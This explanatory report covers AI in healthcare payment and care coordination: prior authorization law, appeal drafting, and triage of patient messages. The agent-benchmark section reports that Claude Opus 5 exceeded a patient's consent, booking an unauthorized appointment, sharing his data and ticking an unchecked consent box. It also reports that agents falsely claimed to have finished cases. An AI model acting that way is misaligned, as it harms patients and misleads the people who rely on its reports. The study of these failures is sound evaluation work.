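*Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) links reports of blanket AI-assisted denials to class actions and congressional investigations. The three best-known lawsuits began in 2023 and concern tools older than Claude. None had reached trial by the end of 2025.

Two of the lawsuits involve nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Families of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of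 contract and bad faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A payer that adopts Claude should check what it has promised members in its own documents.

Humana members make similar allegations about the same tool in a Kentucky case. Humana responds that its physicians make all decisions to deny care.

The Cigna case concerns a simpler program, PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the test or procedure. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says that PxDx isn't AI and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services that patients have already received. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The case is most relevant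 to the prior authorization skill because Cigna was sued even though a doctor had signed every denial.

### Anthropic's own conditions

A payer that uses Claude must also follow Anthropic's usage policy. The version that took effect in September 2025 treats healthcare decisions and insurance coverage determinations as high-risk uses. A qualified professional in the field must review Claude's advice or decision before it becomes final, and the organization must disclose to its customers that it uses AI.

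A payer would be taking a risk if it argued that these conditions don't cover an internal tool for reviewers. Anthropic limits the conditions to uses that reach consumers, but the patient receives the decision, and the policy specifically lists coverage determinations.

The policy makes no exception for approvals. If it applies, a payer that let Claude approve requests on its own would comply with the law in most states but breach its terms with Anthropic.

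### Default mode and strict mode under these rules

The default mode satisfies the rules on who may deny care, because Claude never proposes a denial. The main legal risk is missing the deadline. If a payer adds the arrival date and urgency to the request details, Claude can put the due date in each pend letter and send a clinician any request that is still open a day or two before it is due.

A person should also read the packet before a pend goes out over clinical evidence, at least in the states that restrict delay. A pend over a mistyped code is less risky under those laws because it doesn't concern medical necessity, but it uses up the same seven days.

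Strict mode requires a clinician with the right expertise for every denial based on medical necessity, and the payer's system has to enforce this. Utah's law will also require the clinician to form an independent judgment, which is harder after reading a recommendation to deny. The payer could show the clinician the evidence but hide Claude's recommendation until the clinician has decided.

The federal requirement for clinician review and most of the state laws concern medical necessity, so they may not protect a patient when strict mode rejects a request because the provider is unverified or a code is invalid. A payer might lawfully let a clerk confirm such a denial, but it would still have to give the provider a specific reason.

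The skill's denial letter lacks the details about the reviewer that Washington and Iowa require, so payers in those states have to add them. The decision record should show whether AI contributed to a denial, since Washington's insurers will have to report what percentage of denials involved AI.

In Texas, a payer should leave strict mode off, because a denial that Claude recommends and a physician confirms may still have been made "partly" by an automated system. Sending unmet criteria to a clinician without a recommendation is safer, though Claude's NOT_MET label could raise the same question. A cautious payer would have Claude give the clinician only the criterion and the relevant pages of the record.

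## Preparing requests and appealing denials

Clinic staff and the payer's reviewer use the same coverage policy, but the staff have the patient's whole record, while the reviewer sees only the pages they send. Preparing a request or an appeal mostly means finding the right pages and showing which criterion each one meets.

Anthropic did not release a template for appeals in January 2026. Since June it has published skills for medical coding and for extracting facts from notes. These skills help with parts of an appeal, but a hospital still has to write the procedure that connects them.

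### Which denials a letter can reverse

Some denials happen because the payer never received a document, such as physical therapy notes. Sending the document with a short cover note is often enough to resolve the denial. If the payer accepts a new request, submitting one may be faster than appealing.

When a coding error causes a denial, the clinic should submit a corrected claim. An appeal letter arguing that the patient needed the operation won't fix the code, and the deadline for corrections may pass while the clinic waits for an answer.

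A good letter helps most when the payer has decided that care wasn't medically necessary, because the reviewer may have missed evidence in the packet or never received it. If the patient actually doesn't meet a criterion, the letter has to argue for an exception, which is harder.

The last kind of denial is for a service that the plan doesn't cover at all, such as cosmetic surgery. Evidence that the service works doesn't change what the contract covers, but an appeal can succeed if the payer put the service in the wrong category, for instance by treating eyelid surgery as cosmetic when it restores a patient's vision.

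Medical necessity accounts for a small share of the reasons insurers give for refusing to pay after care. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) breaks down the reasons that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, gave for denying in-network claims. Medical necessity made up 5 percent, administrative problems 25 percent, excluded services 13 percent, and missing authorizations or referrals 9 percent. Another 36 percent fell into an unspecified "other" category. These are shares of reasons, not claims, and one claim can have several reasons. Still, a hospital that sets up Claude to write persuasive appeal letters may find that many of its denied claims needed a corrected form instead.

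### How often appeals succeed

KFF, a health policy research organization, compiled most of the figures below. The Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare totals are from its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the 2025 figures are from its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The nursing figures are from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG).

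| Decisions | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers' standard requests, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, same measure, 2025 | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans, same measure, 2025 | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage requests for skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
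| Traditional Medicare requests, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov in-network claims after care, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | About 34% |

The first two rows were calculated differently, so they don't show that appeals became less successful in 2025. The 2024 figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and count partial reversals. For 2025, KFF used only the largest insurers, left out urgent requests and weighted the results by enrollment.

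KFF notes that a denial may be reversed because it was mistaken or because documents were missing. Each program's rules also matter. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes Medicare Advantage plans look more closely at the first appeal.

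HHS OIG was firmer about skilled nursing, concluding from the 95 percent rate that plans initially denied some patients necessary care. Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and plans reversed 97 percent of its denials that were appealed. The inspector general questioned whether plans train and oversee such contractors properly.

Even here, out of every 100 denials, patients and providers appealed 18 and won about 17, and nobody tested the other 82.

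The overturn rate for one service is also a poor guide to the rate for another. According to AHA, the hospitals' trade association, Medicare Advantage plans overturned 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. A hospital would do better to track its own results by payer, service and reason for denial.

### From the denial letter to the filing

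An appeal can follow these steps. A new request starts at the second one.

1. Read the denial letter. Staff upload it as a PDF, and Claude extracts the reason, the policy cited, the codes and the date.
2. Find the policy. Claude can search Medicare's policies through the CMS Coverage connector, though staff may have to open an LCD themselves. For other insurers, they upload the payer's policy.
3. Match each criterion to dated evidence, using uploaded records or a connection to the hospital's record system.
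4. Add research papers if the policy leaves room for them. Claude can look for these through PubMed.
5. Check diagnosis codes through the ICD-10 connector and the doctor's number through the NPI connector. The clinic needs its own licensed reference for CPT codes.
6. Draft the letter around the criteria in dispute, with a page number for each fact.
7. Have the treating clinician compare the letter with the record and sign it.
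8. File it through the payer's portal, by fax or by mail, and keep the confirmation. None of Anthropic's January connectors can do this.

The third step usually takes the longest. With Anthropic's hospital records skill, *fhir*, Claude can list each note with its type and date, then pass the text to Anthropic's *clinical-note-extract-skill* (2026). Before extraction, the user and Claude agree on what to look for, such as glucose readings and changes in medication. Afterward, Claude checks every extracted value against the passage it came from. This should catch a reading that isn't in the note, but not one that was missed because Claude never opened the note. Anthropic's HIPAA agreement doesn't cover these two skills, as with its other skills.

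If the policy lists its criteria and the patient meets them, a research paper adds little and gives the clinician one more thing to check.

Anthropic's *icd10-cm-skill* (2026) has Claude decide which conditions belong on the claim before it looks for the exact codes. A long-standing illness belongs there only if the clinician dealt with it at that visit or it affected a decision. Anthropic's *procedure-coding*, which covers services, requires Claude to search for each HCPCS code and validate it for the date of the visit, using a lookup tool that the January release lacked.

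When no CPT connector is available, the procedure skill instructs Claude to propose CPT codes from memory and mark them as pending verification, but a later instruction is to output the codes with "no other text". If Claude follows the later instruction, it will omit the warning. The skill also forbids codes that begin with J, which Medicare uses for most drugs that a clinician injects. In an appeal over an infused drug, staff would have to add the drug's code themselves.

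The deadline for filing an appeal depends on the type of insurance. Patients in Medicare Advantage generally have 65 days from the date of the denial notice, and those in Medicaid managed care have 60. Traditional Medicare allows 120 days from receipt of the notice, and most employer and marketplace plans allow at least 180. Staff should take the exact deadline from the notice. If waiting could seriously harm the patient, the doctor can ask for an expedited appeal.

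### An appeal for a glucose monitor

Mrs. Reyes, an invented patient, is 71 and has type 2 diabetes. She takes glipizide, a pill that can lower blood sugar too much. Her doctor ordered a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin that warns of dangerous lows. On 14 September 2026, her Medicare Advantage plan denied it because she doesn't use insulin.

The policy is Medicare's real policy on glucose monitors, LCD L33822. Medicare's equipment contractors use the same text nationwide, and the plan has to follow it. The table uses the criteria that took effect in April 2023. Contractors revise their policies, so staff should quote the version in force on the date of the order.

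| Criterion in L33822 | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| The patient has diabetes | Office note, 20 August |
| The doctor has concluded that the patient or a caregiver has enough training to use the monitor | Prescription, 24 August, which the policy accepts as evidence |
| The prescription follows the device's FDA-approved uses | Prescription and device label |
| The patient uses insulin or has a history of problematic low blood sugar | No insulin; readings of 49, 51 and 47 mg/dL on 3 June, 11 July and 9 August; glipizide reduced on 5 June and 14 July |
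| The doctor evaluated the patient's diabetes in person or by approved telehealth in the six months before the order | Office visit, 20 August |

The case depends on the fourth criterion. A patient who doesn't use insulin can qualify through repeated readings below 54 mg/dL that persist after more than one change in treatment. A single such reading also qualifies if the patient was so impaired that someone else had to help. The plan's reviewer apparently considered only whether the patient used insulin.

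The original request made this mistake easier by giving the diagnosis as E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications, and leaving out the low readings. Claude can use the ICD-10 connector to find E11.649, for type 2 diabetes with low blood sugar but no coma, and E16.A2, for low blood sugar at the level the policy describes. The doctor should confirm that both codes fit the notes.

The main paragraph of the letter could be this short:

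> The plan denied the monitor because Mrs. Reyes does not use insulin. L33822 also covers patients whose glucose repeatedly falls below 54 mg/dL despite more than one change in treatment. Her readings were 49 on 3 June, 51 on 11 July and 47 on 9 August. I reduced her glipizide on 5 June and again on 14 July. The notes are on pages 12 to 19.

The dates matter as much as the numbers because the last low reading has to come after both changes in treatment. If the doctor had reduced the glipizide only once, Mrs. Reyes wouldn't yet qualify this way, and Claude should report that the second change is missing instead of wording the request to hide it. The doctor could then adjust her treatment again and send a new request if the lows continued.

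Suppose Claude's draft also cites the MOBILE trial as proof that monitors help patients like Mrs. Reyes. The trial is real, but its patients had type 2 diabetes and used insulin, as the paper's title on PubMed shows. Citing it would remind the plan of its reason for the denial. The clinic should delete the citation, and the letter doesn't need a replacement because Mrs. Reyes meets the policy's criteria.

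The doctor can file this appeal on her behalf, and it is due by 18 November.

### How good the letters are

*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on letters for kidney drugs. The team, led from the Mayo Clinic, wrote 29 scenarios and used the same instructions for each, asking for a letter of up to 350 words with the diagnosis code, the medical argument and at least one reference. They gave the model no reference material or retrieval tools. Two researchers scored each letter separately, and a third settled disagreements.

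| What they checked | Letters that passed, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| No false statements | 28 |
| Correct ICD-10 codes | 23 |
| Valid citations | 27 |
| Strong clinical reasoning | 26 |

The other three letters had adequate reasoning but left out details a payer might look for. A letter for eculizumab, which raises the risk of meningitis, didn't mention the vaccination the drug's label requires.

These are good results for first drafts. But the scenarios were fairly simple and included the relevant facts, so the study didn't test whether a model can find them in a long chart. The researchers also didn't send the letters to payers or compare them with letters by doctors. High scores for reasoning may not mean a higher chance of approval.

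### Coding mistakes that a lookup would miss

Diagnosis coding was the weakest area, with errors in six of the 29 letters. Most involved the stage of chronic kidney disease. ChatGPT-5 put patients whose kidney function was around 46 to 50 on the standard scale in stage 3b (code N18.32) instead of stage 3a (N18.31). In another letter, it listed two codes for the same blood vessel disease, one with kidney involvement and one without.

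An ICD-10 lookup would probably have passed these codes, because they are all valid. The model erred in applying them to the patient. A connector is more useful for catching codes that don't exist, have expired or are too general to bill. It could also have displayed the two contradictory descriptions side by side, making the conflict easier to notice.

A hospital can measure the connector's benefit by having Claude code the same visits with and without it, using the hospital's own notes. A professional coder would then score both results without knowing which used the connector. The coder should count invalid codes separately from valid codes that don't fit the patient, since the connector may reduce only the invalid ones.

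### Catching a bad citation

The false statement in the Mayo study was a citation in a letter for Velphoro, a drug that lowers phosphate. ChatGPT-5 cited the INNO2VATE trial, which tested an anemia drug. In a letter for nedosiran, it used data on a different drug, lumasiran. It also linked to a genuine guideline, but the link didn't open.

Checking that a link works would have caught only the last of these. To catch the other two, someone has to open the source and compare its drug, disease and patients with those in the letter, which takes a minute or two with an abstract. They then have to find the passage that supports the claim, which may require the full paper. For a coverage policy, it helps to search the document for the exact words the letter quotes.

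Automatic checks can give a hospital too much confidence when it prepares requests and appeals. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether a payer will deny a claim, explains the risk and cites the payer's policies. The researchers tested it on 100 high-risk claims from a synthetic dataset with fictional payers. On average, 98 percent of the numbers in a report matched the system's evidence, and 214 of 216 policy citations were valid.

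A citation counted as "valid" if the cited passage existed and the system had retrieved it, whether or not the passage applied to the claim. In the paper's worked example, the claim is for outpatient care and the payer is Harvest Grove Insurance, but the report supports its advice with rules on inpatient care from three other insurers. Those citations would pass the test, and the system rated the relevance of its information at 0.92 out of 1.

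The same report includes an instruction for staff to write a narrative linking the patient's knee replacement, a biologic drug and migraine. The system had detected only that claims with this combination often fail. If the record did not support the link, a clinician who signed the narrative would be making a false statement to the payer.

Campos and colleagues' results support using software to trace each number and citation to its source and having a person decide whether the source fits. The researchers did not measure whether their reports prevented denials or won appeals.

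### When an agent handles the whole case

Besides drafting, an AI agent could contact the insurer, fill in forms and file the appeal. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested agents that do this kind of work for patients in *BABA-Bench*. They turned 47 real cases from a patient advocacy service into simulations where the agent has to find out who pays, gather documents and get the patient's permission before sharing information. They ran 14 models three times on each case.

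Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6 percent of its runs, more than any other model, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 percent of its runs. Across all models, 28 percent of the runs that reached the right outcome broke at least one rule.

Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent. In one case, a man seeking a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. Claude then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic he had never authorized and gave the clinic his birth date and member ID, citing his consent for the primary care office. It had also ticked a box stating that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, although it never asked him.

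Consent may cause fewer problems for a hospital, because HIPAA generally lets providers send records to a payer to get paid. But for any user, including a hospital, an agent that fills in every field of an appeal form may tick a box confirming a fact on the signer's behalf that nobody checked.

The agents also reported success on cases they had not completed. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32 percent came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88 percent of the time. A hospital should therefore count an appeal as filed only when it has the payer's confirmation.

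The most useful result for a hospital is that two models did much better when the researchers gave them a verified sequence of steps for each case. The share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. All the agents already had general guides to advocacy work, so general advice wasn't enough. Staff who know a payer's forms, contacts and filing route should write them down for Claude instead of leaving it to find them.

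Vasudevan and colleagues did not compare the models with human advocates, and their 47 cases, all from one service, were too few to rank the best models.

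## Sorting patient messages, coordinating care and summarizing records

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude can help care teams with "a large volume of patient portal messages, referrals, and handoffs". A patient portal is the website or app where patients see their test results and write to their clinic. Claude would pick out what needs immediate attention and make sure nobody forgets the rest. On its product page, Anthropic now advertises that Claude can sort hundreds of daily messages in seconds.

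Researchers have tested language models on real patient messages, with very uneven results. There is much less evidence on referrals and handoffs.

### What the clinic has to build

A clinic that wants Claude to sort patient messages needs software that sends each message to Claude and returns the answer to the inbox, because none of the connectors that Anthropic released in January can access a clinic's inbox. This software must stay within the limits of Anthropic's HIPAA agreement. The clinic also needs written urgency levels, a list of who handles each level at each hour, and a fallback.

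The inbox software needs a fallback because Claude will sometimes be unavailable or return an answer that the software can't read. When that happens, the patient's message should go into an ordinary queue that staff read in order of arrival, not into the low-priority queue. Every evening, the software can also check for missing messages by comparing the number that arrived with the total in all the queues.

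Kaiser Permanente in Northern California trained its own language-processing system on about 20,000 messages that nurses and doctors had helped label. The system labels each message by topic and forwards it to a regional team of medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists and doctors, with a faster route for urgent messages (Kaiser Permanente Division of Research). A clinic that uses Claude may not need that many labelled messages, but it still needs people to answer the messages Claude forwards.

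### A triage procedure

Outside emergency medicine, there is no accepted scale for the urgency of a patient's message, so Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) wrote one with clinicians at a regional medical center for *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*. Its six levels are based on how soon the patient needs care. The deadlines in the last column are invented examples, and each clinic would set its own.

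| Level | What the patient needs | Staff respond within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency care now | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Care the same day | 1 hour |
| 3 | A visit in the next one to three days | 4 hours |
| 4 | A visit, at no particular time | 1 working day |
| 5 | Advice but no visit | 2 working days |
| 6 | No medical attention | 3 working days |

A clinic can't meet a 15-minute deadline at midnight if nobody is on duty. It has to either staff the top two levels around the clock or tell patients clearly, before they write, where to go in an emergency.

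Suppose Mr. Dalton, an invented patient, asks for a refill and mentions that his shoes feel tight and he has been sleeping in his recliner. The clinic could handle his message like this:

1. Claude checks for danger signs on a list that the clinic's doctors wrote, such as chest pain, trouble breathing or thoughts of suicide. Mr. Dalton mentions none of them.
2. Claude reads the message together with his diagnoses, medications and age. He has heart failure, so swollen feet and trouble lying flat may mean that fluid is building up.
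3. Claude assigns level 2 and quotes the words that led to it. If it can't decide between two levels, it picks the more urgent one.
4. The software sends the message to the nurse on duty and the refill request to the pharmacy team. A system that allowed only one topic per message might have sent all of it to the pharmacy.
5. Staff read the low-priority queue at fixed times, whatever level Claude gave those messages.

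The second step is less reliable than it looks. Clinicians who compared messages for Gatto and colleagues found the record useful for breaking ties between patients whose messages seemed about equally urgent. But some of the models the researchers trained did no better with the record than without it. A clinic can test Claude by running Mr. Dalton's message twice, once with heart failure on his problem list and once without. If the level stays the same, Claude is probably not using the record.

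The fifth step limits the harm when Claude assigns a message the wrong level. If staff read the low-priority queue twice a day, an urgent message there waits about half a working day. If they read it only when they have time, the message could wait much longer, because newer ones keep going ahead of it. Gatto and colleagues suggest ranking messages partly by how long they have waited, since some health systems require a reply within 72 hours.

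### Misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are urgent. Its tool catches 90 percent of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

The tool finds 18 urgent messages and misses 2. It also flags 49 of the 980 non-urgent messages. Staff therefore see 67 flagged messages, of which about one in four is urgent. Most flags are wrong, even though the tool rarely flags a non-urgent message, because non-urgent messages far outnumber urgent ones.

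Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a tool. This one sorts 949 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 94.9 percent. A tool that never flagged anything would score 98 percent but miss all 20 urgent messages.

Many tools give each message a score and flag those above a threshold. The clinic can lower the threshold to catch more urgent messages, but then it gets more false alarms:

| Threshold | Urgent messages caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
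|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more urgent messages but adds 39 false alarms, a tradeoff most clinics would accept. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more urgent message and adds 98 false alarms.

Staff have to answer all 1,000 messages eventually, so a false alarm mostly changes the order in which they read them. But false alarms can also delay urgent messages. If one nurse reads 30 flagged messages an hour, 67 flags take a little over two hours and 166 take about five and a half. An urgent message at the end of the longer list could wait that long even though the tool flagged it.

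The clinic can shorten that wait by ranking the messages instead of only flagging them. Gatto and colleagues have a model compare two messages at a time and choose the more urgent one. An inbox of 30 messages makes 435 pairs, and the messages that win the most comparisons go to the top. The researchers run each pair in both orders, because a model may favor whichever message comes first.

Their best model chose correctly on 77 percent of pairs of real messages from a US hospital. It was right on 92 percent of pairs at least four levels apart and 72 percent of pairs less than two levels apart. Models without special training got between 53 and 70 percent of these pairs right. The answers used for scoring came from another model's reading of what the doctor had told each patient to do, so some of them may be wrong.

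### Tests on real messages

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test that includes Claude. It used 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, leaving out purely administrative ones. Three physicians read each message without seeing any AI output and found a hazard in 165. The hazards included heart symptoms, pregnancy problems, mental health crises and drug use.

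Two other studies took place in specialist clinics. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* (Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues) compared six models with five neurologists on 503 messages to an epilepsy clinic. *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on messages from Kaiser Permanente patients with blood cancers. The second study counted a message as urgent if a clinician should see it within 24 to 48 hours.

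| Study | Model | Urgent or hazardous messages missed | Other messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 13% |
| Basu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 14% |
| Basu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Under 1% |
| Moura Junior and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2% | 21% |
| Moura Junior and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12% | 13% |
| Moura Junior and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | 43% | 5% |
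| Nguyen and colleagues | Kaiser's classifier | 2% | 16% |

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models, caught only 49 of the 165 hazards, even though the researchers had instructed it to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. It also raised 237 false alarms.

The way patients write seems to explain part of the difference. Basu and colleagues also gave the models 41 physician-written scenarios, in which Claude caught 22 of 27 hazards. The real messages had simpler sentences and were three times as likely to contain slang or other informal language. When the researchers added eight similar messages with the correct answers as examples, Claude caught all 27 hazards in the scenarios but only 36 in the real messages, fewer than before. A clinic that tests Claude on tidy, made-up messages could therefore get excellent results but learn very little about how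 well it handles real ones.

The task was also harder in the Medicaid study. An epilepsy clinic can look for a fairly short list of dangers, such as new seizures and reactions to medication, while a Medicaid patient's texts can contain almost any kind of danger. The models saw one message at a time, without the earlier conversation. Even the tools the researchers had trained on similar messages did only a little better than chance at telling hazardous messages from harmless ones, which suggests that the text often didn't contain enough information to tell them apart. But the physicians mostly agreed about which messages were hazardous, so they saw something the tools didn't detect.

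The researchers could miss fewer hazards only by flagging most of the inbox. Their preferred screen, a simple statistical model, caught 85.5 percent of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 73 percent. Basu and colleagues consider the model usable if clinicians review every flag, but a clinic that has to review nearly three-quarters of its messages first might as well read all of them promptly.

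Simple keyword rules did even worse, catching 10 of the 165 hazards. They are still worth running alongside Claude because they cost almost nothing and keep working when Claude is unavailable, but a clinic shouldn't rely on them to catch what Claude misses.

The good results from the specialist clinics are based on only a few urgent messages. Moura Junior and colleagues report that five of the six models missed no urgent messages among those on which all five neurologists agreed. Judging by the published rates, this group contained only 13 urgent messages, so the true catch rate could be as low as 75 percent. The table uses the larger group, in which at least three neurologists agreed. It contained about 60 urgent messages, and GPT-5 missed one. Even after training together on the labels, the neurologists disagreed on almost a quarter of the messages.

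The percentages Nguyen and colleagues report are consistent with a test on about 100 messages, in which the classifier caught 41 of 42 urgent messages and wrongly flagged 9 of the 58 others. In that sample, about four in five flags were right. Urgent messages make up a much smaller share of a real inbox. If 4 percent were urgent, as the study's totals suggest, the same error rates would produce about 39 correct flags and 149 false alarms per 1,000 messages, so only about one flag in five would be right.

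### A sorting tool in daily use

The tests above don't show whether patients get faster answers. The best evidence on that comes from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which has used its own sorting tool since March 2023. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, researchers there analyzed more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. Clinicians' response time for the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

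The sorting tool probably doesn't account for all 17 hours, because Kaiser also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer portal messages, and sorting helps only if someone is available to read them.

The tool put 81 percent of messages in the right category, up from 44 percent under the old system, in which patients chose the category themselves. That is a good reason not to rely on patients to mark their own messages as urgent. Kaiser also set the tool to accept more false alarms for serious symptoms, such as shortness of breath, because missing those symptoms does more harm. The Permanente Federation describes the tool as custom-built, so its results don't carry over to Claude.

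### Differences between patients

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether a model's advice changes when patients describe the same problem differently. They changed or removed the patient's gender in patients' forum posts and other written cases, or made the wording more emotional or hesitant. Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

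GPT-4o did slightly better than the physicians on the original cases, 91.7 percent to 90.5 percent, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the wording became more colorful. Changes in tone usually affected the models more than changes in gender did.

Some of the rewriting may also have altered the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewriting. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of two other models fell by 13 or more. The study did not include Claude, and all five models it tested are fairly old.

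The models in this study also tended to recommend more care than patients needed, but those in the Medicaid study missed most of the hazards. A clinic therefore can't assume that a language model will be overcautious.

Gatto and colleagues found that their models' performance varied with the patient's age and gender. Basu and colleagues reported results by sex and race, but they warn that groups with fewer than 30 hazards are too small for reliable conclusions. With 20 urgent messages per 1,000, a single clinic would have the same problem and would need many thousands of messages to compare the miss rates for, say, older men and younger women.

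Testing with rewritten messages takes less data. The clinic could take 200 old messages, have staff rewrite some to sound more anxious, more casual or less fluent without changing the symptoms, and count how often Claude changes the triage level.

When Claude is tested on old patient messages, the record may also show what happened after each message was sent. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) describes two cases in which a physician had to check whether a model's reply had used such later information, although the researchers had told the models not to use it. Removing the later notes before the test is safer, because otherwise Claude may recognize an emergency from the hospital admission that followed.

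### Drafting replies

Anthropic also advertises drafted replies to routine questions on its product page. A drafted reply can do harm even if Claude chose the right urgency level for the message. In the radiation oncology study, one reply by Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned medication that wasn't in the patient's chart. Another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer that doesn't require fasting.

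AI drafts can also leave out what the clinician knows about the patient. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, the drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing (reported in Patient Care Online, 2026).

A clinic could start with replies that contain no medical advice, such as how to book an appointment, and have staff approve each one. If Mr. Dalton's message went to the refill team and Claude drafted a note saying his prescription was ready, the sorting mistake would be much harder to notice.

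### Keeping track of referrals and handoffs

In a referral, one clinician asks another to see a patient. In a handoff, one clinician or team passes responsibility for a patient to another, for example at the end of a shift or when the patient leaves the hospital. Both create a task for someone, and either can fail without anyone noticing.

A tool that sorts incoming messages can't find a lost referral, because a lost referral produces no message. The specialist's office doesn't know about the patient, the patient assumes someone will call, and the referring doctor assumes the visit took place. To catch these referrals, the clinic needs a list of open tasks, each with an owner, a due date and the event that closes it.

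Suppose a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist. The referral can get lost at several points, and at each one the sign is that something expected by a certain date is missing. The time limits in this example are invented.

| What should happen | Sign that the referral is lost |
|---|---|
| The cardiologist's office accepts the referral | No acceptance after three working days |
| The patient gets an appointment | No date after two weeks |
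| The patient goes to the appointment | The date has passed and there is no visit note |
| The cardiologist sends a report | No report a week after the visit |
| The referring doctor acts on the report | Nobody has opened it, or nobody has ordered the test it recommends |

Ordinary software can compare these dates more reliably than a language model. Claude is more useful for work that involves reading. It could read a hospital's discharge letter, find the request for another CT scan in three months, and propose a task if nobody has ordered the scan. It could also match a faxed report to the original referral.

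The most dangerous mistake is closing a task too early. If Claude matches a report to the wrong patient's referral, that referral disappears from the list and nobody will look for it again. AI agents are prone to this kind of error. In Vasudevan and colleagues' tests, they often reported success on cases they hadn't finished. The software should close a referral only when it has a link to the report, and a staff member should confirm that the report matches the patient's name and the question in the referral.

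The person taking over a task should also have to accept the handoff. If a hospital doctor asks the patient's family doctor to check a kidney test next week, the task should stay with the hospital doctor until someone at the family doctor's office accepts it. Otherwise, each doctor may think for a few days that the test is the other's job.

There is little research on whether language models can do this work. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of 100 invented referrals to eye surgeons, but did not test whether patients are seen after they are prioritized. Moura Junior and colleagues say researchers still need to study handoffs and ways to check that someone has acted on a message, among other things.

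Anthropic's paid message on Axios, *How health systems navigate patient data with Claude*, describes Qualified Health, whose platform uses Claude to search clinical data for patients who qualify for a treatment or follow-up. The University of Texas Medical Branch uses the platform to find patients its staff might otherwise overlook, including some with heart failure. These patients may need care that nobody has ordered yet, whereas a referral tracker follows up on existing orders. The message includes no error rates.

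### Invented facts and omissions in summaries

A clinician taking over a patient's care or a payer's reviewer may want a summary instead of 300 pages of notes. The summary can be wrong because it includes something that isn't in the record or leaves out something that matters.

A patient may need a knee replacement but have been unable to have physical therapy because a recent stroke made it unsafe. Writing "completed 12 weeks of physical therapy" in her summary would invent a fact. Writing only "no physical therapy" would be accurate, but omitting the stroke would make it look as if she had skipped the treatment.

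The omission is harder to notice. A reader who doubts the 12 weeks of therapy can search the record for the therapist's notes and find none. Nothing in the other summary would prompt a reader to look for a stroke. To find an omission, someone has to read the record itself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

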